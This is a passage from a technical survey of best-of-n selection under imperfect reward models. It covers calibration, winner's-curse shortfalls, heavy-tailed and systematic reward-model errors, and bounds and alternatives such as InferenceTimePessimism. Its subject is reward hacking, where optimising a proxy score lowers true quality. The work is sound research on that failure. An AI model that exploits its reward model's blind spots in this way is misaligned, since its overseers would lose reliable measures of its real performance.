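No imperfect score can meet both conditions when the average true reward is finite. Bickel and Mallows proved this in *A Note on Unbiased Bayes Estimates* (1988). If the variances are also finite, the proof is short. The first condition implies E[SR] = E[R²], and the second implies E[SR] = E[S²]. Then

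E[(S − R)²] = E[S²] − 2E[SR] + E[R²] = 0,

so the score always equals the true reward.

The conditions conflict because they require different variances. An error that averages zero given the true reward adds to the spread of the scores, so the scores must vary more than the true rewards. Calibrated scores must vary less than the true rewards because they leave out whatever the reward model cannot detect. In the worked example, the variance is 1 for the true rewards, 2 for the raw scores and 0.5 for the calibrated scores.

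A response whose true reward is 2 above the mean has an average raw score of 2 but an average calibrated score of only 1. Even so, the winner's calibrated score equals its true reward on average. The previous section's theorem, which put the winner's expected score at or above the best true reward in the pool, does not apply to calibrated scores. Here the winner's calibrated score averages 1.09, while the best true reward averages 1.54.

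Both conditions can hold for a noisy estimate in one case, when every value on the whole number line is equally plausible under the prior. *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors* (Consonni and Veronese, 1993) discusses such priors, which have no finite mean, and describes them as representing information so poor that the analyst takes any observation at face value. They do not fit responses from an actual language model, which cluster around some typical quality for each prompt.

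### When the score understates the winner

The shortfall can also be negative. If each raw score's distance from the mean in the worked example is multiplied by 0.25, the same response wins. Its expected score is 0.54, and its expected true reward is still 1.09. The score understates the winner by 0.54 on average, even though the Jensen gap over fresh draws is positive, also at 0.54. The understatement grows with n. At n = 1,000, the winner's expected score is 1.15 and its expected true reward is 2.29.

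For any positive multiplier c, the shortfall is (c − ρ)·s·m_n. The table gives the shortfall for the best of ten when both variances equal 1. The winner's expected true reward is 1.09 in every row.

| Multiplier c | Interpretation | Winner's score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error averages zero given the truth | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | Prior variance of 4 instead of 1 | 1.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.71 | Same spread as the true rewards | 1.54 | 0.45 |
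| 0.5 | Calibrated | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Half the calibrated lead | 0.54 | −0.54 |

### Calibration across prompts is not enough

Developers who check calibration usually pool responses to many prompts, because a single prompt rarely has enough responses with known quality. Pooling can hide overestimation. Suppose the average true reward varies between prompts with variance 3, true rewards within a prompt vary around that average with variance 1, and the score errors have variance 1. Over the whole dataset, true reward has variance 4 and the scores have variance 5. Multiplying each score's deviation from the overall mean by 4/5 then calibrates the scores across the dataset.

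Within a prompt, however, the reliability is only 1/2. On average, the winner of ten leads its prompt's average by 2.18 points in raw score. The adjustment reduces this lead to 1.74, but the real lead is 1.09. Differences between prompts cancel on average, so the expected shortfall over prompts and draws is 0.65. This is the earlier mistake of assuming a prior variance of 4, which is correct for a response to a random prompt, when the variance among candidates for the same prompt is 1.

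The adjustment turns a raw score of 2 into 1.6, which is what responses with that score are worth on average over all prompts. But they are worth 1 on average on a prompt whose responses average 0, and 3 on a prompt whose responses average 4. A random response often gets a high score because responses to its prompt are good in general. The winner's competitors share that advantage, so luck accounts for more of its lead over them than of a random response's high score.

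Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, study the same problem in experiments that compare several treatments. In one example, taken from the statistician Stephen Senn, half the variance in the true effects of ten treatments is common to all ten, and the highest measured effect is 3.25. The estimate of that treatment's true effect is 0.65 based on its measurement alone, but 0.40 after accounting for the fact that it was the highest of ten.

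Lu and Deng prove that the winner's estimate is too high if the candidates' errors have a smaller share of their variance in common than the true values do, too low if they have a larger share, and unbiased if the shares are equal. In the example with prompts, the shares would be equal if the scores also contained a prompt-level error with variance 3. The multiplier that calibrates the whole dataset would then be 4/8, which is also correct within each prompt.

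Using every candidate's score removes the bias without such luck, because the other scores carry information about the prompt. With ten candidates in the original example, the correct estimate for the winner is 0.97 times the pool's average score plus 0.5 times the winner's lead over that average.

Real judges can show a similar pattern. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-scoring response achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice.

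Those figures imply that a one-point difference in judge score corresponds to about half as large a difference in the label between responses to the same prompt as it does across the whole dataset. A linear calibration fitted to the pooled data would therefore overestimate the winner's advantage over the other candidates by about a factor of two.

Training can make a reward model better at comparing responses across prompts but worse at ranking responses to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models on groups of human-rated responses, with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. They then pooled responses from many prompts and kept the highest-scoring 30%. For the larger of two model sizes, adding the term raised the average rating of the kept responses by 0.118 points on a scale of 0 to 4. But the model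 trained without it was slightly better at ranking two responses to the same prompt, choosing correctly 76.1% of the time against 75.3%.

### The missing zero and unit

All these calculations assume that scores and true rewards have the same zero and the same unit, but training on comparisons determines neither. Adding a constant to the scores does not change any Bradley–Terry prediction, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that this constant can differ for every prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly notes that if the training data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, they provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

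The unit is also a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by assuming, among other things, that the random part of a comparison has a logistic distribution with scale 1. If annotators' judgments are twice as noisy as that in units of true reward, they will choose as if the responses were half as far apart, and training will produce scores with about half the spread. In the worked example, calibrated scores would shrink to roughly a quarter of the raw scores, and the shortfall would be negative.

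Uncertainty has a smaller effect in the same direction. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a reward model, response A's lead over response B has a mean of one unit and a variance of 1. The best prediction is then that annotators will choose A about 70% of the time, compared with 73% if the lead were certain to be one unit. A 70% preference corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.8.

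The shortfall has no definite value until someone chooses a zero and a unit, so a reported shortfall is hard to interpret without knowing that choice. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the reference policy's responses have an average score of 0. They scale the scores of the gold reward model, the large model that stands in for true reward, to a variance of 1. They then rescale each proxy so that it predicts held-out comparisons as well as possible. Other conventions give different values. In the worked example, the shortfall is 0.45 when scores and true rewards are given the same spread, and zero when the scores are fitted to true reward by regression.

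Work on reward models often uses "calibrated" in another sense. *WildReward* (2026) calls a reward model well calibrated if the score difference between two responses predicts how often the model ranks them correctly. A model can meet this standard perfectly and still have an arbitrary zero point on each prompt, so meeting it does not determine whether there is a shortfall.

Any transformation that keeps a prompt's scores in the same order, such as a change of zero or unit, leaves the winner, V_n and the regret unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This changed no best-of-n choice, but it made selection from a pool of many prompts worse for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. The prompt-level part of the scores therefore carried information, even in models trained only on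 comparisons.

Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, that a numerical true reward exists when people only supply comparisons. They measure quality by the win rate, the probability that a response is better than a random one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. This also allows a measure of the shortfall that doesn't depend on units. In the worked example, the response chosen from ten scores higher than 91% of the policy's responses on average, but is truly better than only about 80%.

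## The case that the tail of the errors decides the outcome

A developer choosing how many candidates to sample may care more about whether another candidate will improve the answer than about how accurate the winner's score is. Neither the shortfall D_n nor Jensen's inequality shows whether it will, because D_n and the expected maximum score can both grow whether the chosen answers get better or worse. According to the tail account, the answer's improvement depends on how good the highest-scoring responses are, and therefore on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

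### The selected value as a weighted average

Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at score quantile u. This is the calibration curve plotted against score rank instead of score. The n candidates are independent draws for one prompt, and tied scores have probability zero.

The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), as the first section showed. Because the candidates are independent, a winner at quantile u has an expected true reward of g(u), like any other response there. Averaging over the winner's quantile gives

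V_n = ∫ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The budget only changes the weights on the curve.

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more candidate. A new candidate changes the choice only if it outscores the current winner, and V_n then changes by the difference in g between their two quantiles. The current winner is below a given level u with probability uⁿ, and the newcomer is above it with probability 1 − u. If g is smooth with slope g′, it follows that

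V_(n+1) − V_n = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) · g′(u) du.

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is never negative, so V_n can fall only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of a tenth candidate depends mostly on the slope of the curve around the 90th percentile of scores, and the value of a hundredth on the slope around the 99th.

### How many times can the selected value turn?

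Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, V_n either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point as n increases. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, improvement followed by decline (reward hacking), decline followed by improvement, and steady decline. If the theorem held in general, a developer who saw V_n start to fall after rising could safely stop increasing n, because V_n would never rise again.

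The theorem is too broad as stated. For example, the calibration curve g(u) = 9u − 16u² + (25/3)u³ rises until about the 42nd percentile, falls until the 86th and then rises again. The weighted average gives V_1 = 1.25, V_2 = 1.33, V_10 = 1.26 and V_100 = 1.32, so the selected value rises, falls and rises again as the budget grows. The proof wrongly applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the budget.

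Gui and colleagues prove that V_n has no more turning points than the calibration curve, so if the calibration curve has a single peak, V_n has at most one. A curve averaged over many prompts may have several peaks even when each prompt's curve has only one. This could happen, for example, if selection starts to fail early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

### What an extreme score implies

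Whether the curve falls at the top depends on what most likely produced a very high score. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct (true reward 1), half are wrong (true reward 0), and the score is the true reward plus an independent error. A score of s then requires an error of s − 1 if the answer is correct and s if it is wrong. The odds that the answer is correct equal the error's probability density at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

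If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, these odds are e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit as s increases. A score of 10 requires an error of 9 if the answer is correct and an error of 10 if it is wrong. Both are extremely improbable, but an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely, so the answer is almost certainly correct.

If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1, both tails are exponential. The probability density falls by a factor of e with each extra unit of error, however large the error already is, so the odds are e to 1 at every score above 1.

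Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, and its density eventually falls like 1/s⁴. An error of 100 is almost as probable as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

| Score | Chance of being correct, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
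| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues generalize this to any bounded true reward with independent additive error. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls far out in the upper tail. As n grows, V_n approaches the average true reward of the policy's responses after each reward level r has been given an extra weight of e^(λr). There are three cases:

- For normal error, λ is infinite, and V_n approaches the highest true reward the policy can produce.
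- For Laplace error with scale b, λ is 1/b, and V_n levels off between the average and the maximum.
- For heavy-tailed error such as Student's t, λ is zero, and V_n returns to the average of random selection.

In the example with correct and wrong answers, the effect on accuracy is clear at ordinary budgets.

| Budget n | Accuracy with normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
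| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 73% | 72% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| Limit | 100% | 73% | 50% |

The expected maximum score rises in all three columns, so the Jensen gap over fresh draws is positive and growing in each of them.

Independent errors cannot make V_n fall, whatever the distribution of true reward, if the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for the normal and Laplace distributions. Gui and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any other smooth error density there is a true reward taking only two values for which the calibration curve falls somewhere.

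### A growing shortfall with improving answers

With normal errors, the winner's score grows without limit, roughly like σ√(2 log n), but its true reward is bounded, so the shortfall also grows without limit. In the example with σ = 1, increasing n from 10 to 1,000 raises the winner's average score from 2.22 to 4.04 and its average true reward from 0.83 to 0.97. The average shortfall grows from 1.39 to 3.07, even though the winner is wrong 3% of the time instead of 17%.

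A developer who stopped sampling because of the growing shortfall would give up most of that improvement. But the improvement takes many candidates. A perfect selector would fail only when all the candidates were wrong, which happens about 0.1% of the time at n = 10. A reward model with normal errors of this size still fails 3% of the time at n = 1,000.

### Earlier results on tails

Two papers from 2024 reached similar conclusions for selection in general. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between a measure and the true goal among the options that score highest on the measure. With a bounded goal and exponential error, this correlation drops to zero beyond some threshold, and further selection has no effect on the goal. With normal error, it approaches zero very slowly. If the error follows a power law with a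 thicker tail than the goal, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting for higher scores makes the outcome worse.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the average true reward of responses that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of true reward is sufficiently lighter, this average approaches that of unselected responses. If the error tail is lighter than exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. Both results require the errors to be independent of true reward, but Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption.

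Best-of-n may avoid the heavy-tail problem because it moves the output only modestly from the reference policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a bound on the expected reward of the selected response that grows only like (log n)^(1/θ) if the probability of a reward above t falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failure possible in training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, where a model can reach an enormous score while barely changing.

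The bound is consistent with the three cases above because it limits how high the score can go, and V_n can return to the average of random selection even when the score grows slowly. For example, errors whose tails fall like e^(−√t) satisfy the condition with θ = 1/2 but still have λ = 0. Student's t errors have power-law tails, which do not satisfy the condition for any θ.

### When worse responses have noisier scores

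Normal errors are safe in this account only if their spread is the same at every level of true reward. Suppose that the error is normal with a standard deviation σ(r) that depends on the true reward r. The log density of a score s is then

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)² + smaller terms.

At very high scores the s² term dominates, and it depends on true reward only through the spread of the errors. A very high score is therefore evidence that the response came from the reward level with the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if one level has a larger spread than all the others, V_n approaches that level. If that level is below the policy's average reward, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking a response at random.

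*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* works out the same effect for two groups, correct and incorrect answers, each with normally distributed scores. The group with the higher mean score tends to win when n is small, and the group with the larger standard deviation wins once n is large enough. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger standard deviation, accuracy therefore rises and then falls towards zero. If incorrect answers have the higher mean and the smaller standard deviation, accuracy falls at first and later recovers.

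The paper estimates when the incorrect answers catch up by comparing the two groups' highest scores. The highest of n scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover budget,

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)].

For a difference of 1 in the means and 0.3 in the standard deviations, n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 260.

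The formula roughly estimates the n at which the maxima are equal, not the n at which accuracy peaks. Suppose half of the answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Direct calculation puts the peak accuracy at about 71%, near n = 15. Accuracy is still 64% at the estimated crossover of n = 260, and it does not fall back to 50% until about n = 3,400. A developer who drew 260 candidates would be using about 17 times as many as peak accuracy requires and would select a correct answer less often.

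The estimate is also very sensitive to the standard deviations. With the means still one unit apart, a difference of 0.5 between them gives a crossover of about 7, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 270,000. A small error in measuring the standard deviations could therefore make an immediate problem look like one that no developer would encounter, or the reverse.

### Simulated tests

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings with n up to 512. They combined three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. Each setting used 20,000 sets of candidates. They counted a decline only when the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

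| Distribution of true reward | Clear decline | Plateau or unclear | Still highest at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Two values | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

With uniform true reward, all 24 declines came from Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, and they appeared at every level of correlation. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a decline. Declines were less common when true reward was normal. A normal distribution has no maximum, so exceptionally good responses can compete with those that have extreme errors.

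A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. For the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best budget from 12 to 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.495 to 0.296 standard deviations of true reward. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the best budget was 128 and the drop was 0.018 standard deviations.

Another 12 settings had normal errors whose spread depended on true reward. When better responses had noisier scores, V_n was highest at n = 512 in all six settings. When worse responses had noisier scores, V_n clearly fell in four of the six. The largest drop was 1.94. Since the best possible response was only 1.73 above average, selection ended up worse than random choice. In another of those four settings, the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but V_n peaked at n = 32.

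Noisier scores for bad responses do not always make V_n decline. Gui and colleagues also tried errors proportional to the size of the true reward, which made the scores of the best and worst responses equally noisy. The very highest scores still tended to go to the best responses, and V_n never clearly fell.

These simulations mostly satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so they test the mathematics and how soon the limits matter, but they are not evidence about which kind of error trained reward models make.

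### Do the limits matter at practical budgets?

One objection is that a limit as n goes to infinity may have little to do with a system that draws 16 or 64 candidates. For example, Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom in theory eventually return V_n to the average of random selection, but in the simulations V_n was still rising at n = 512. By Gui and colleagues' estimate, the advantage over random selection shrinks roughly like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, that factor is 0.81 for ν = 30 and 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

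The same paper gives a general bound. Suppose two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction d of scores. Their selected values at budget n differ by at most

(range of true reward) · (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ),

because the difference matters only if at least one candidate comes from that top fraction. The bound is at most n·d times the range. A defect in the top 0.01% of scores can therefore change V_n by no more than 1% of the range at n = 100. Its full effect appears only when n approaches or exceeds 1/d, which is 10,000 here.

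However, a defect can determine the best budget long before it has its full effect. Suppose true reward equals the score quantile, except in the top fraction d of scores, where it is zero. The selected value is then

V_n = n/(n + 1) · (1 − d)^(n+1).

With d = 1%, V_n is highest at n = 9 and 10, where it is 0.81, and it falls to 0.36 at n = 100. With d = 0.01%, it is highest at n = 99 and 100, where it is 0.98. An extra candidate raises the winner's average quantile by about 1/n² and adds about d to the chance of selecting a defective response. These effects balance, and V_n peaks, when n is near 1/√d rather than 1/d. If the defect is rare, V_n falls only slightly just past the peak but much further at larger n.

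Heavy tails can also matter at budgets that developers use. For answers that are correct half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best budget is 5, 11 or 22–24 when the errors follow Student's t distribution with one, three or five degrees of freedom. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest an even stricter rule for heavy-tailed errors, that the share of options selected should be no smaller than the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true goal. At a correlation of 0.95, that would mean keeping about the top third, roughly equivalent to best-of-3. In the simulations, the best budget at this correlation was 32 even for the heaviest tails, so the rule seems too cautious for best-of-n.

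The bound also limits what a developer can learn from testing. Even if V_n rises at every budget up to 100, the top 0.01% of scores could contain a defect that has almost no visible effect at those budgets. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any curve measured up to a finite budget, there is another calibration curve that fits the measurements almost equally well but under which V_n eventually falls back to the average of random selection. Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into otherwise normal ones has this effect. So a test up to n = 100 can justify a budget of 100, but not one of 10,000.

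## The case that reward-model error is systematic and not noise

The tail account mostly treats the error in a score as a random draw. In the systematic-error account, the error is repeatable and depends on features of the response, as when the reward model gives credit for length. Selection then favors responses with the features the model overrates, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an extreme example.

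Researchers have identified many preferences of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, bullet points and vague answers that touch on many aspects of a question, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds exclamation marks. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on picking a correct answer over an incorrect one, and found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

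### Credit for length

A small change to the normal model gives the effect of such a preference. For one prompt, let true reward R and length L be jointly normal across the policy's responses, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with correlation r. The reward model measures true reward perfectly but adds b points per unit of length, so S = R + bL and the scoring contains no randomness. The scores have variance s² = 1 + b² + 2br. Averaging over the draw of the candidates, the same regression argument as in the calibration account gives

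V_n = m_n · (1 + br)/s and D_n = m_n · b(b + r)/s.

If length is unrelated to quality (r = 0) and b = 1, the best of ten has an expected true reward of 1.09 and a shortfall of 1.09. Independent normal noise with variance 1 gave the same figures. A repeatable error that is unrelated to quality therefore has the same effect as noise over fresh draws of responses.

The results differ if the error is related to quality, for example if longer answers to this prompt tend to be worse (r = −0.5). With b = 1, the winner's expected true reward drops to 0.77. With b = 2, it is 0 for every n, so selection does no better than picking a response at random. With b = 3, the best of ten has an expected score of 4.07 but an expected true reward of −0.29, which is worse than a random response.

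In this model, V_n is a fixed multiple of m_n, so it either always rises or always falls as n grows. V_n can rise first and fall later only if the relationship between score and quality changes near the highest scores.

### A large shortfall without noise

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* constructs an example of such a change. An analyst chooses a number t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to its maximum at t = t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. For instance, t could be the length of an answer that improves with detail until it turns into padding. The analyst has unlimited noiseless data, spread evenly over all values of t, but can only fit a straight line through the origin.

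If the maximum outcome is 1, the least-squares line has slope (1 + t₀)/2. For t₀ = 0.99 the slope is 0.995, so the model's prediction is highest at t = 1, where it predicts an outcome of 0.995 but the true outcome is 0. The model is excellent by ordinary standards, with a mean squared error of only 0.0033. On 99% of the options, its prediction is too low by at most 0.015.

The defect affects best-of-n more as n grows. If the candidates are random values of t scored by the line, the winner's expected true reward rises from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.87 at n = 14, then falls to 0.63 at n = 100 and 0.10 at n = 1,000. The winner's expected score keeps rising with n, and at n = 100 it is 0.99, which overestimates the expected true reward by 0.36.

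Fresh data would produce the same line, so averaging retrained models would not remove the error, and checking against a second model trained on separate data would not reveal it. A more flexible model could fit the bend, but it would need regularisation, which pulls its predictions towards simpler ones to prevent overfitting. The paper constructs another example in which regularisation alone causes a large overestimate.

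The paper also simulates a realistic problem, assigning refugees to cities to increase employment. In the simulated data, no assignment can do better than a random one. The usual method, which fits a model and uses its predictions to value the chosen assignment, still estimates a gain of about 60%. Published studies of refugee assignment report gains of 22% to 75%. The method could have produced similar figures without any real gain, though the simulation does not show that the published gains are false.

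Testing a reward model on ordinary responses can miss systematic error. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measure a model's reliance on features such as length by fitting a linear combination of those features to its scores. The coefficients depend on which responses are included in the fit, so a correction can reduce the length coefficient to exactly zero on test responses and still leave some reliance on length among the responses that optimisation favours.

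### Two proxies for the same five answers

A systematic error can help at first or do harm immediately, depending on which responses it affects. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows this with two reward models, A and B, and a policy that can give only five answers to a prompt. All scores and true rewards are between 0 and 1, and each reward model always gives the same answer the same score.

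| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Model A overrates the two rarest answers, and model B overrates the most common one. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest score and F_i is the total probability of answer i and all lower-scoring answers, best-of-n selects answer i with probability F_iⁿ − F_(i−1)ⁿ. Under model A, for example, best-of-eight selects answer 3 with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 55%.

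| Budget n | Winner's score, model A | True reward, model A | Winner's score, model B | True reward, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With model A, true reward peaks at n = 8, when the pool is likely to contain the excellent answer 3 but often contains neither of the overrated ones. By n = 100, the chosen answer is slightly worse on average than a random one. With model B, adding even a second candidate lowers true reward, because the worthless answer 1 becomes more likely to be chosen. In both cases the expected maximum score rises with n, as Jensen's inequality requires.

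Model A would do well on most tests. It ranks two random answers differently from true reward only 3.7% of the time, and its root-mean-square error over the policy's answers is 0.13. For model B these figures are 50% and 0.64, so a test on a few dozen ordinary answers would reveal its errors.

Wahi argues that distance from the reference policy alone does not determine how much harm an optimisation method can do. With model B, adding a second candidate moves the output by at most 0.19 nats but removes over 40% of the expected true reward. With model A at n = 8, the selected answers are more than twice as good as random ones, even though the limit is 1.20 nats.

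### A bound that needs no model of the noise

The shortfall is bounded even without assumptions about the errors. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the scores under the reference policy, so that e² is the average of (S − R)² over the policy's responses to the prompt. The candidates are independent draws.

1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at score quantile u by w = n·u^(n−1). The shortfall is therefore the average of w·(S − R) over the reference policy's responses.
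2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of S − R is e.
3. The average of w² is the integral of n²·u^(2n−2) from 0 to 1, which is n²/(2n − 1).

Hence

D_n ≤ e · n/√(2n − 1).

For large n, the right-hand side is close to e·√(n/2). Tied scores can only lower the average of w², so the bound still holds.

A constant error inflates e without affecting the choice, and a second version of the bound removes its effect. Because w averages 1, the shortfall at budget n exceeds the shortfall at n = 1 by at most the standard deviation of the error times (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). The square of this factor, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), is the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy, a measure of distance based on squared probability ratios. Mroueh (2024) derives it in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For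 Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, along with bounds for several other divergences.

An error confined to a small group of high-scoring responses produces a shortfall close to the bound. Suppose the scores are exact except in the top 1/n, where they exceed true reward by c. Then e² = c²/n, so c = √n·e. The winner comes from that group with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. For large n, this is about 63%, so the shortfall is about 0.63·√n·e, or 89% of the bound. The table gives shortfalls as multiples of e and includes, for comparison, independent normal noise among equally good candidates.

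| Budget n | Normal noise | Error only in the top 1/n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.34 | 7.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 20.0 | 22.4 |

With e = 0.1 and n = 100, c is 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top 1% of responses could then all score 1 but be worthless, which would give a shortfall of 0.63. Normal noise with the same root-mean-square error would give a shortfall of 0.25. At n = 100, the straight-line model's shortfall of 0.36 is also close to its bound of 0.41. At n = 10, its shortfall is only 0.04, against a bound of 0.13, because ten candidates seldom include one from the defective top 1%.

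### Coverage and the case against best-of-n

The bound limits how far the winner's score can exceed its true reward. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a similar argument to compare the winner with the output of a better policy, the comparator, which the developer would like to match. How good the winner can be relative to the comparator depends on e and on coverage, which describes how readily the reference policy produces the comparator's responses.

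Coverage is measured by C, the ratio of a response's probability under the comparator to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the comparator's responses. A larger C means worse coverage. If 1% of the reference policy's answers are correct and the comparator gives only those answers, in the same proportions, every ratio is 100, so C = 100.

No selection method can avoid some loss. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, some combination of true rewards and reward model with error e makes it fall short of the comparator by at least √C·e/4. Best-of-n does worse than this in the worst case. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its loss is at most

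C/n + √n·e.

The first term accounts for drawing too few candidates. Responses that are more than M times as likely under the comparator as under the reference policy make up at most C/M of the comparator's output, because the average ratio is C. Somewhat more than M candidates are enough to approximate the rest, so n candidates miss about C/n of the output. The second term accounts for errors in the scores and grows at the same rate as the bound on the shortfall.

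The best compromise is n ≈ (C/e)^(2/3), which makes the loss about (C·e²)^(1/3). With C = 16 and e = 0.001, that is 0.025, compared with 0.004 for √C·e. A more careful analysis would not remove this gap, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses on the order of e^(2/3) whatever the budget. They also construct cases in which the loss grows like √n·e. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) derives this second result again, with a cap because bounded rewards limit the loss.

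Best-of-n falls short because a developer has to increase n to find rare good responses, but a larger n also makes the selection favour high scores more strongly. This conflict is mild if the comparator's largest probability ratio, and not just the average, is modest. In the example with 1% correct answers, a few hundred candidates almost always include a correct one. Suppose instead that a comparator behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives responses that the reference policy produces once in a million draws. C is again about 100, but the largest ratio is 10,000, and a few hundred candidates will almost never include the rare responses. When the largest ratio is bounded, tuned best-of-n achieves a loss proportional to e, up to a logarithmic factor.

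The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate parameters. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by

max(0, (S − λ)/β),

where the developer sets β and the algorithm chooses the cutoff λ so that the multipliers average 1. This distribution maximises the expected score minus a penalty on the average squared multiplier, the same quantity that appears in the bound on the shortfall. The algorithm approximates it by drawing candidates and accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Since β determines how strongly the selection favours high scores, extra candidates only improve the approximation.

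With β = e/√C and enough candidates, the loss is at most a constant times √C·e, which matches the limit for any method. The guarantee doesn't weaken as n increases, though actual performance can fall to the guaranteed level if it starts above it. The method needs about √C/e candidates to reach that level, or 4,000 in the numerical example, where the best budget for best-of-n is about 600. It also requires choosing β, and the best value depends on e and C, which a developer may not know.

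### The case for tuned best-of-n

Sriraman and Block object to measuring a reward model by squared error because doubling every score changes the squared error without changing any best-of-n choice. They instead use the pairwise error p, the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank two random responses from the reference policy differently. A tie in only one ranking counts as half an error. They measure success by the win rate.

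Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reward model and the true reward rank a fraction p of random pairs differently, they therefore rank at most a fraction n·p differently among pairs containing a best-of-n winner and a random response. The winner's true win rate is then at most n·p below the win rate computed from the reward model's scores.

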